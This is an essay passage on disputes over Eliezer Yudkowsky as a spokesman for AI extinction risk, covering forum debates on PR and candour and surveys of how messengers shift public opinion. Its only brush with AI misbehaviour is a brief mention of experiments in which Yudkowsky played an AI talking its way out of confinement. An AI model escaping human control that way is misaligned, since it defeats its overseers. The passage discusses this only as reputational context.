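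Reviewers on LessWrong agreed with part of Salamon's post. One accepted that meeting a standard is a limited task while avoiding offence is an unlimited one, but wasn't sure that "honour" and "PR" were the best names for them. Another kept returning to the post and found it very relevant in January 2023, when effective altruists were arguing about PR after the collapse of FTX, but wanted examples from Salamon's own life and more practical advice. On the EA Forum, a user who liked the post still thought that worrying about PR was sometimes a necessary evil, because a candidate for office has more to lose than a niche organisation does. Yudkowsky faced some of the same problems as a candidate because he was asking governments for a treaty.

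The most direct criticism came from a LessWrong user who thought hiring PR people was an obvious solution and could not understand why the community hadn't done it. The user complained that Salamon had never explained what was wrong with professional PR, yet everyone agreed with her. The user also argued that if the community really was trying to save the world, each person it put off made the world slightly more likely to end.

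The discussion had begun with the example of one participant's brother, who had decided not to worry about AI because Yudkowsky seemed "culty". The brother cited the banned thought experiment about a vengeful AI and Yudkowsky's secrecy over some experiments in which he played an AI talking its way out of confinement. A PR adviser might well have foreseen trouble over both, but different clothes could not have helped.

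An opponent answered that any statement alienates someone, and asked whether LessWrong should also avoid offending creationists. The user concluded, "LessWrong has no PR department, LessWrong needs no PR department!" Others sensibly replied that a group can avoid its worst offences without trying to please everybody, and that leaving a thing unsaid is different from lying about it. The opponent then fell back on a narrower claim, that PR always puts a filter between what people believe and what they say in public, and that many LessWrong users did not want one. That is true and fairly describes what they enjoy about the site, but appearing on national television is a different job from commenting on a forum.

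### "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy"

In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour took the case for candour much further. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* they described an argument they had heard from too many people in AI safety. These people thought it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this wasn't feasible, and that an advocate who asked for it would sound extreme and lose influence over smaller measures. They concluded that it was better to support the smaller measures and be tactical about the rest.

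Leahy and Alfour called this lying because they considered it a lie to hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads people, whatever the intention. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company promises to add safeguards, or pause, as its models become more dangerous. They thought many people who praised such policies in public believed in private that a saner world would already have stopped. As a result, people had often told Leahy and Alfour that they were a minority voice even within AI safety, and company leaders could present a moratorium as the most extreme position. The clearest public calls for a stop they could name came from Yudkowsky and Soares.

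If they were right, respectable people had helped make Yudkowsky look like a crank by leaving him to say alone what they also believed. The user who had evaluated grants made the same point from a more sympathetic position. This user thought the warning would sound much less weird if fifty people from well-known institutions said openly that they put the risk of extinction above 10%, so that it did not come only from "that weird, longstanding kooky-guy, Eliezer Yudkowsky."

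Critics first objected to the word "lying". The most upvoted reply on the EA Forum pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it has a better chance, as long as they don't conceal their preference for $20. Another user found it disturbing that the most popular response to a post about extinction was about its style. The critic who wrote the reply answered that the objection wasn't only about style, because loaded definitions make it harder to find out who is right. Both had a point. Like the fedora, the word distracted people from the message.

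A more damaging objection was that Leahy and Alfour had misjudged what the people they criticized believed. They wrote that without a stop, the chance that everyone would die was above 10%, and that many people in AI safety believed this but would not say so. A LessWrong user who knew many of those people replied that plenty of them thought other policies could bring the risk below 10%. If so, they were not hiding the belief that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. Paul Christiano, who had been singled out as "the loudest silence", appears to have replied in a comment that he had never hidden his views and had often said that building AI later and more slowly would be safer.

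The hardest cases to judge fell between staying silent and lying. The user who had evaluated grants thought it was normal in politics to campaign on AI-designed bioweapons while worrying more about an AI takeover, provided the bioweapons worry was genuine, but considered a misleading answer to a direct question a lie. Another user cited a Senate hearing at which Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, was asked how much risk AGI posed and how soon. Matheny said he didn't know, and moved on to audits and the supply of computing power. This user believed Matheny had stronger views than that. A third thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie.

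That third user also thought that getting climate scientists to say publicly that the danger was real had helped, while pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt. The user argued that, by analogy, AI researchers should say that AI could be catastrophic, but nobody should push them to call for a pause they don't favour.

Leahy and Alfour wanted to police messengers too. They urged readers to tell anyone who privately favoured a stop to say so publicly and unequivocally, and they asked readers to stop making excuses for anyone who wouldn't. They were pressing people to say more, while Yudkowsky's critics mostly wanted him to say less or say it better. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour admitted that the first post had lacked nuance. He now defined a lie as anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs, which includes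 accidents and excuses that honest people repeat from their group. He wanted people who lie to face some consequence, but did not want anyone to insult or excommunicate them. Under that definition, the TIME article's unclear sentence about nuclear war would count as an accidental lie, so Yudkowsky's critics could have cited Alfour.

### The paid debate of 2026

Yudkowsky's $10,000 debate with the anonymous "AI lab director" took place in early May 2026. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, moderated it on his personal YouTube channel rather than on the show. Shapira announced the event in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026), when the money was already in escrow. As Shapira understood it, Yudkowsky didn't need the money but thought there should be a way for someone to show they were serious about debating him, and $10,000 seemed a good threshold. The challenger had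 donated $100 to the podcast with the message "Cause I dumb" and had been taunting Yudkowsky on Twitter for weeks.

Yudkowsky wore a steampunk outfit for the occasion. Afterwards, *please be serious* asked him to stop making public appearances and stick to writing. The post argued that he lacked the charisma and credentials that might have excused the clothes, and that each appearance therefore hurt the cause. It also quoted him as saying that he might dress differently if it ever looked like "the difference between death and life", but would more likely withdraw from public view. The post argued that this was self-defeating, since people could still do a lot about AI.

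The post objected to one of Yudkowsky's bookings, criticized his clothes and asked him to stay silent permanently. The objection to the booking was the most successful, and even one of his defenders agreed that it was probably wise to avoid anonymous opponents. Taking the money may have been a bigger mistake than agreeing to face such an opponent. According to one listener, the challenger said he had arranged the payment to gain legal grounds for restricting what Yudkowsky says about AI. Whether or not any court would take that seriously, it is a better reason to refuse a stranger's $10,000 than the complaint about clothes.

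The clothes divided people more. One commenter refused to demand that public figures give up harmless fun because the public might boo. This commenter would have agreed with the objection to the goggles for a meeting with the president, but considered the debate unserious and noted that its video had only 17,000 views. The commenter thought it would be sad if a tired man over 40 who expected the world to end couldn't wear cool clothes, and likened the demand to asking a gay person to hide their sexuality for public approval. The author laughed at the comparison, since Yudkowsky had worn normal clothes before, and pointed out that opponents could use the video for years to make him look like an unqualified grifter.

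Another listener, replying to a different critic of Yudkowsky's outfit, had heard only the audio and thought Yudkowsky was the more serious of the two speakers. To this listener, the other man had prepared nicknames and puns but had few facts. This is only one person's reaction, but it is the closest the dispute came to testing whether the hat mattered, and it suggests that the outfit did distract viewers from a decent performance.

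The request for silence had the least support. One defender thought Yudkowsky did have credentials, since he was a famous public intellectual who had founded a big AI non-profit and written a well-known book, which was far more selective than a college degree. The defender also wrote that nobody else was clearly better at explaining the subject. The author suggested Soares and proposed a poll with a bet on the result. The defender didn't want to run a poll but was willing to bet, guessing that Yudkowsky would rank in the top tenth of the population for public speaking.

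A commenter soon made the same kind of criticism of the author, complaining that defending AI-written prose and putting AI-generated images in blog posts also made the movement look less serious. "Saving the movement starts with you," the commenter wrote. The author replied that a blog post isn't a public appearance and that nobody takes its writer for a spokesman. The reply was reasonable, but once people accept that anyone may criticize how others make the movement look, they will find something wrong with nearly everyone.

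### 300 votes out of 571

The author's main evidence that Yudkowsky put people off was a poll on whether people should take him seriously, held on r/samharris, a Reddit forum for fans of the podcaster Sam Harris. Of the 571 respondents, 300 said no. The defender hadn't seen the poll before but considered it good news because Yudkowsky had persuaded about 45% to take him seriously while arguing for a surprising and alarming conclusion.

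The author answered that the question was about Yudkowsky, not his conclusion. You can think someone's argument is very bad and still take the person seriously, as the author did with William Lane Craig, a philosopher who argues for the existence of God. The author is right about the wording, but people don't always answer a question as worded. Someone who considers extinction by AI ridiculous will probably answer no about Yudkowsky without considering whether a better spokesman would have changed their mind.

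The 571 voters were not a random sample of the public. They read a forum about one podcaster, saw the poll and chose to vote. Some probably knew Yudkowsky from Harris's show, while others may have known only his reputation. Even in a random sample of that size, the 52.5% who said no would be close to a tie, because the margin of error is about four points either way. The other 271 may not all have said yes, since the poll may have offered more than two answers.

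The poll also did not compare Yudkowsky with anyone else. If the same people had voted on Hinton and only 100 had said no, it would look as if Yudkowsky was a bad messenger. If 290 had said no to Hinton, the problem would be the message, and replacing Yudkowsky would achieve almost nothing. The poll recorded one forum's opinion of him at one moment. It did not measure whether he changed anyone's mind or what effect his hat had, though the author called it the best evidence available on whether he persuades a general audience.

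### Soares's case for courage

Soares's 2025 essay on courage, published shortly before the book, is the most developed argument against softening a claim to make it respectable. He thought listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they will treat the belief that AI will kill everyone as shameful if you seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if you present it as an obvious, serious threat. He described a dinner where he had encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what worried them. The boldest remark anyone made was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official described much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity, starting in perhaps three years.

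Soares meant courage in what people say. He thought a speaker could name the real danger while being perfectly polite and telling a senator there was no need to agree. So his argument doesn't justify rudeness or a bad choice of debating partner.

His other evidence was mixed, as he admitted. Of about seven national security professionals approached to endorse the book, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most people who worked in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. Those politicians presumably thought that agreeing openly would harm them, as the cautious advocates had argued.

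Soares and a friend who had helped to draft SB 1047, the California AI bill, drew opposite lessons from its veto. Soares had advised the drafters to talk openly about extinction. The friend concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial even without such talk. Soares thought it had failed to get its point across, because politicians talked about it as a burden on a normal industry. He also thought that a bill that asks for annual reports to prevent the end of the world looks suspicious. One critic asked who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting it if it had been stronger, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against it surely wouldn't have.

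The same critic thought the dinner story showed which worries officials already shared, and had little to do with how confidently anyone expressed them. Another commenter, who put the risk nearer 25% than 90%, could not honestly tell people that the race should simply stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. The commenter compared this to Iranian leftists saying that the Shah's regime had to go. They were right in a sense, but they could not tell from that what would replace it. People with views like this need a more complicated message to be candid, and pressing them to be bold would make them less honest.

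It is also unclear how far the case applies to 2023. A commenter who agreed with Soares about 2025 had spent much of 2023 writing a report, and remembered fierce resistance behind the scenes to words like "extinction" and even "AGI". Soares's friend conceded that courage seemed to be working by 2025, but wasn't sure it would have worked for the bill. Yudkowsky wrote for TIME in 2023, so his critics may have been right about the risk he took, even if he helped make the subject easier to raise later.

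### When advice is useful

The people who complained about Yudkowsky seldom seem to have told him first. Private advice about clothes or manner lets a speaker change without losing face, and doesn't draw anyone else's attention to the fault. In a comment on the Eye of Sauron post, a user who had attracted big audiences on social media offered to help anyone in the field think through strategy. False statements, however, need a public correction because the audience has already heard them. Alfour also preferred to argue in public, because he thought an opponent who hears a good counter-argument in private can prepare an answer and never has to admit having been caught out.

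Advice is also easier to use when it is about something a person did. Yudkowsky could have followed the instruction "Say who would be firing at whom" in a minute. One critic of the TIME article had instead called him obnoxious, which he could act on only by withdrawing. The same problem arises when people police affiliations. In Shapira, *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, the head of PauseAI US recalls calling the philosopher Joe Carlsmith a sellout because he joined Anthropic. One of Soares's readers wanted advocates to have the courage to call AI company staff evil. Another was willing to say that the staff were committing an atrocity, but not that they were evil, because if that judgment is wrong, an apology can't undo having told the world to shun someone.

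The most useful critics of Yudkowsky tried to add another speaker. If Leahy or Miles had gone on Lex Fridman's podcast and done badly, Yudkowsky would still have been available. People who campaign to silence him have to be right both about him and about who would replace him. *please be serious* argued that Soares would do the job better, and arranging a debate for Soares didn't require Yudkowsky's permission.

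## What surveys and experiments show about messengers

A fair test of Herd's argument would have randomly assigned viewers to watch either Yudkowsky or Hinton present the same scripts. To cover the rest of the dispute, researchers could add a company head, a senator and a priest as presenters, ask viewers which policies they support as well as what they believe, and ask again a month later.

Hovland and Weiss used this design in 1951. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, they gave students identical articles and varied only the source. They attributed an article on whether anyone could build an atomic submarine to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's position when they trusted the source, against 7% when they didn't. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared.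 Some students had moved back from the trusted source's view and others had moved towards the distrusted source's, apparently because they remembered the argument better than who had made it.

If AI risk works the same way, someone whom Yudkowsky irritated in March might partly agree with him by April. But Oppenheimer and Pravda differ much more in credibility than a professor and a self-taught researcher do, and the students had heard of both, while most Americans had never heard of Yudkowsky.

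The experiment would also need a lot of people. If estimates of the chance of extinction, on a scale from 0 to 100, have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 1,100 people per speaker for a good chance of detecting a three-point difference. An online panel could supply that many, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment on AI risk. Existing studies each lack at least one part of the design, usually an argument that stays the same for every speaker.

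### Hawking, Musk and PewDiePie

The Existential Risk Observatory, whose founder wanted Hinton, Bengio and Russell to appear in the biggest media, had started testing media items before the spring of 2023. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes its first study, by Alexia Georgiadis, in which 500 American and Dutch participants, in ten groups of 50, watched or read one item per group. The videos featured Elon Musk, the YouTuber PewDiePie and, on CNN, Stephen Hawking. The articles came from CNBC, Salon, Vox, the Washington Post and two Dutch newspapers. None of the titles mentions Yudkowsky, Hinton or Bengio.

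Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing their item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. They also listed the most likely causes of extinction, and between 26% and 64% of participants, depending on the item, moved AI up their list or added it.

The study had no control group. Participants answered the same question before and after watching a video about AI ending humanity, so they could have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and some of the rise may be politeness. The study also didn't check whether the effect lasted.

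The CNN clip did especially well, and a reader suggested this was because Hawking had a reputation as a genius and was not politically divisive. Jakub Kraus replied that CNBC's article was also mostly about Hawking but had not done especially well. He added that most of the CNN clip was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker whom he thought an excellent speaker. The clip may therefore have done well because of Barrat, whom few viewers had heard of, rather than Hawking. Nobody could tell, because the clip and the article differed in far more than who was speaking.

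### Yudkowsky against Hinton, Russell and Marcus

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran a second round, with 50 Americans for each of seven items. The items included Yudkowsky's TIME article and a Fox News article about an AI "godfather" who thought extinction was "not inconceivable", a phrase Hinton had used on CBS. None of the titles mentioned Bengio.

| Item | Rise in mean estimate of extinction (percentage points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10 scale) | Rise in likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause (0–10 scale) |
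|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, article by Yudkowsky | 11 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| CNN, interview with Stuart Russell | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on the pause | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| The Economist, on stopping AI "going rogue" | About 8 | 1.5 | Between 0.3 and 1.2 |
| Fox News, video of the White House's response | About 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| TIME, article by Barten and Yampolskiy | About 4 | 1.3 | Between 0.3 and 1.2 |
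| Fox News, article about Hinton | About 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Yudkowsky's TIME article raised readers' estimates of extinction risk the most, and the article about Hinton was one of the two that raised them the least. In the same month, Yudkowsky's critics expected nearly the reverse. The result counts against the prediction that the TIME article would simply alienate people, although these 50 readers had been paid to read it.

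The items differed in both argument and outlet, so the ranking doesn't show that Yudkowsky was a better messenger than Hinton. Yudkowsky had written a long argument, while Hinton had offered CBS hardly any. Only 55% of the people who read the Fox article had some trust in Fox News, while more than 80% of those shown items from TIME, CNN, CNBC or The Economist trusted the outlet. Peter Wildeford had also warned, in a comment on the first study, that 74% of the people on Prolific, which supplied the participants, had voted for Biden over Trump. A more conservative sample might have ranked the items differently.

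The two TIME articles are easier to compare because they share an outlet. Yudkowsky's article raised the estimate by 11 points, while the one by Roman Yampolskiy and Otto Barten, the Observatory's founder, raised it by about 4. But both raised concern by 1.3 points, so the ranking depends on the question.

Groups of 50 are also too small to rank the items reliably. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference between two items would be about eight points. The gap between 11 and 4 could then be chance, and the gap between Yudkowsky's 11 and Russell's 9 would not be evidence of a real difference. Russell's result seems to come mostly from a minority whose answers changed a lot, because the median in his group hardly changed.

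The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory later said that a leading AI professor in a trusted outlet seemed to work best. The answers about policy fit this better than the extinction estimates do. The Observatory asked whether AI labs should pause work on systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. Across all the items, the share answering yes rose from 24% to 39%. It was highest after the items featuring Russell and Marcus, at 54% each. The Observatory also asked whether the government should impose a pause if the labs didn't act, and 52% said yes after Marcus and 44% after Russell, against an average of 35%.

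These results are weak evidence that Yudkowsky frightens people while professors win them over to a policy. Russell and Marcus had argued on television for the pause the survey asked about, whereas Yudkowsky had written that it did not go far enough. The Observatory gives only the final percentages for those two groups, which may already have been keener on a pause. The referendum question measured how likely people were to vote, not how they would vote.

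### Random assignment among AI experts

Only one of these studies assigned texts by different authors at random and included a comparison text. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field gave AI experts one of four readings:

- an excerpt by Russell summarising the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals
- an essay by Bill Joy, a computer scientist, mostly about the dangers of other technologies
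- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a WIRED news story about AI that did not mention extinction

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. The four texts had similar effects, though readers found Russell's the most plausible and convincing.

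Of 111 experts, 87 continued past the reading, so about 22 saw each text. With groups that small, the study could reliably detect a difference between two authors only if it was roughly six times the size of the radical flank effect. Each author had also written something different, so even a clear win for Russell could have been due to his argument rather than to who he was. The result mainly suggests that five minutes' reading is unlikely to have much effect on experts, whoever wrote the text. Herd had found the same with his friend from DeepMind.

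### Soares at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counter-arguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event for the paper *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

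About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) didn't change their answer. How the others changed theirs depended on how much they already knew.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
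|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One further person had never heard the arguments.)

Soares is nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, so Herd's account predicts that some newcomers would react against his argument, but none of the 15 lowered their estimate. Listeners, particularly the newcomers, also became more confident in their answers, as you would expect if they had understood the argument and not just been startled by it.

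The experts moved the other way, as Herd would have predicted, but only two of them moved. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counter-arguments, but two people are too few to support an explanation.

The event is still a weak test of Herd's argument, which was about busy strangers who catch part of a podcast. These people had chosen to spend an evening at a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. The main analysis leaves out another 40 people who answered only the first survey, some of whom may have left because they disliked what they heard. Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study, and some people may have raised their answers out of politeness to him, although the survey was anonymous. Nobody else gave the same talk to a similar audience, so there is no way to tell from the study whether Bengio would have done better.

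The average rise of about six points is close to the 6.8 points in the Observatory's first study, where the speakers included Musk and PewDiePie. This is only weak evidence that hearing the case at all matters more than who makes it, because the audiences and questions differ so much.

### The YouGov polls of April 2023

On 3 April 2023, five days after the TIME article, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 46% were either very concerned (19%) or somewhat concerned (27%). In the same poll, YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69% said they would support it and 13% said they would not.

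The poll doesn't show whether Yudkowsky made the public more or less receptive to warnings about AI, because YouGov had no earlier answers to the same question and so couldn't measure a change. Americans had also just had several months of news about ChatGPT, and the pause question itself cited the open letter.

In any case, Yudkowsky's audience was too small to move the national figure much, because the overwhelming majority of people polled hadn't heard him. One LessWrong commenter's estimate implied two million listeners for his Lex Fridman interview. Even if all of them had been American adults, and he had either persuaded every one to worry about extinction or put every one off, the national figure would have moved by less than one percentage point.

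Saying they are "concerned" doesn't commit respondents to much either. YouGov repeated the question from 7 to 11 April, after different preceding questions, and again found that 46% were concerned about AI ending humanity. It also asked about eight other ways humanity might end. AI ranked fifth of the nine, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), while a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion.

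That second poll also tested something close to a messenger effect by randomly giving its 1,000 respondents one of three versions of the pause question. Support was 57% when the question didn't mention who wanted a pause, 61% when it cited the technology leaders and their fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With about 333 people per version, the leaders' endorsement could have raised support by as much as eleven points or lowered it by as much as three. But if more than a thousand technology leaders moved opinion by only about four points, a single podcast guest with better manners was unlikely to move it much.

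Other wordings changed the level of support for a pause more. In a Rethink Priorities poll of 2,444 adults on 14 April, 51% supported a pause on AI research after reading arguments on both sides, according to a list compiled by AI Impacts. The list also shows 49% support for a legally enforced pause, in a poll for an advocacy group that favours caution, and 80% for a six-month pause, in another YouGov poll in which almost nobody was undecided.

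### Opinion from 2023 to 2026

YouGov has repeated its extinction question, with small differences in whom it sampled.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November to December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March to April 2026 | 45% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov (2023), the 2024 one from a report by MarketingProfs, both 2025 figures from YouGov (2025), and the latest from YouGov (2026).

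Concern fell by ten points in the twenty months after April 2023. During that time Hinton left Google and won a Nobel Prize, Bengio published his essay, and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement. It would be wrong to infer that the professors reassured the public, or to credit Yudkowsky with the 46% or blame him for the fall.

The same polls allow a rough check on polarization. If opinion had become more polarized, more people should have chosen the extreme answers, "very concerned" and "not at all concerned". Together these made up 36% of responses in April 2023, 41% that November and 34% in spring 2026. The increase in 2023 came from people who were "not at all concerned", whose share rose from 17% to 23% and later fell to 16%. That is consistent with a backlash, but it is unclear against whom, because by November the public had heard from Hinton, Altman and many others as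 well as Yudkowsky.

A political divide opened after 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% by about September 2026. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Herd had feared a repeat of the climate debate, in which half the public became more sceptical, but conservatives' concern about AI barely changed while liberals' concern rose. Yudkowsky is unlikely to have caused the divide, because there was almost no gap in 2023, when he was most prominent.

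One series does have a measurement from before the podcasts. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and it was still 52% in June 2026. At most, any one messenger contributed part of that 14-point rise, alongside ChatGPT, GPT-4 and everyone else who was in the news. Pew's question also covers jobs, privacy and anything else people dislike about AI.

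The Existential Risk Observatory measures something closer to what advocates wanted. It asks Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years and counts how many mention AI unprompted. Its post *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The five-point rise in the four months to April 2023 came around the time of Yudkowsky's first interviews, but ChatGPT was also new then. The ten-point rise in 2026 was larger, though perhaps no faster. The post tentatively attributes it to faster progress in AI and heavy coverage of misbehaving AI systems that summer. It also cautions that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself, since some participants plainly don't take the questions seriously.

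Polls from September 2026, like those from April 2023, can be mistaken for evidence that warnings raised public concern about AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) placed its poll "in the wake of warnings from industry figures", which describes the timing but is not evidence that the warnings affected the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is far above YouGov's 45% from the spring, but "could potentially threaten" is weaker than "will cause the end", and AI agents had been in the news between the two polls.

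Belief may also be the wrong thing to measure. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled around the start of June thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. Even among those who expected extinction, more than nine in ten did not rank AI that highly. Most studies of messengers would have counted these voters as successes, because the studies measured how likely people thought extinction was, not what they would give up to prevent it.

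### Scientists who ask for a policy, and company heads who warn

Kulveit avoided campaigning for any policy in his Czech interviews, and many scientists worry that such campaigning will damage their credibility. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether this happens to climate scientists. They showed 1,235 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. The versions ranged from a report of a recent finding to a demand for a particular policy.

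People found the scientist about equally credible in five of the versions, including one in which he called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear plants. Trust in climate scientists as a group did not differ significantly between the versions. So taking a position did not in itself reduce the scientist's credibility, but an unwelcome position could, without obviously reducing trust in his colleagues.

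If this holds for AI, professors can ask for regulation fairly safely, since 75% of Americans in YouGov's spring 2026 poll wanted more of it. Yudkowsky's support for airstrikes is more like the invented scientist's support for nuclear plants, so the damage might have been limited to him, which is roughly what ThomasW expected in 2023. But the scientist was a stranger with one Facebook post, not the public face of climate science. Many listeners in early 2023 knew of no AI safety advocate except Yudkowsky.

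Americans trust company heads much less. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. People who distrust Sam Altman might dismiss a warning from him as advertising, or they might think that things must be bad if even he admits it. The poll asked about trust in general, so it doesn't show which reaction is more common.
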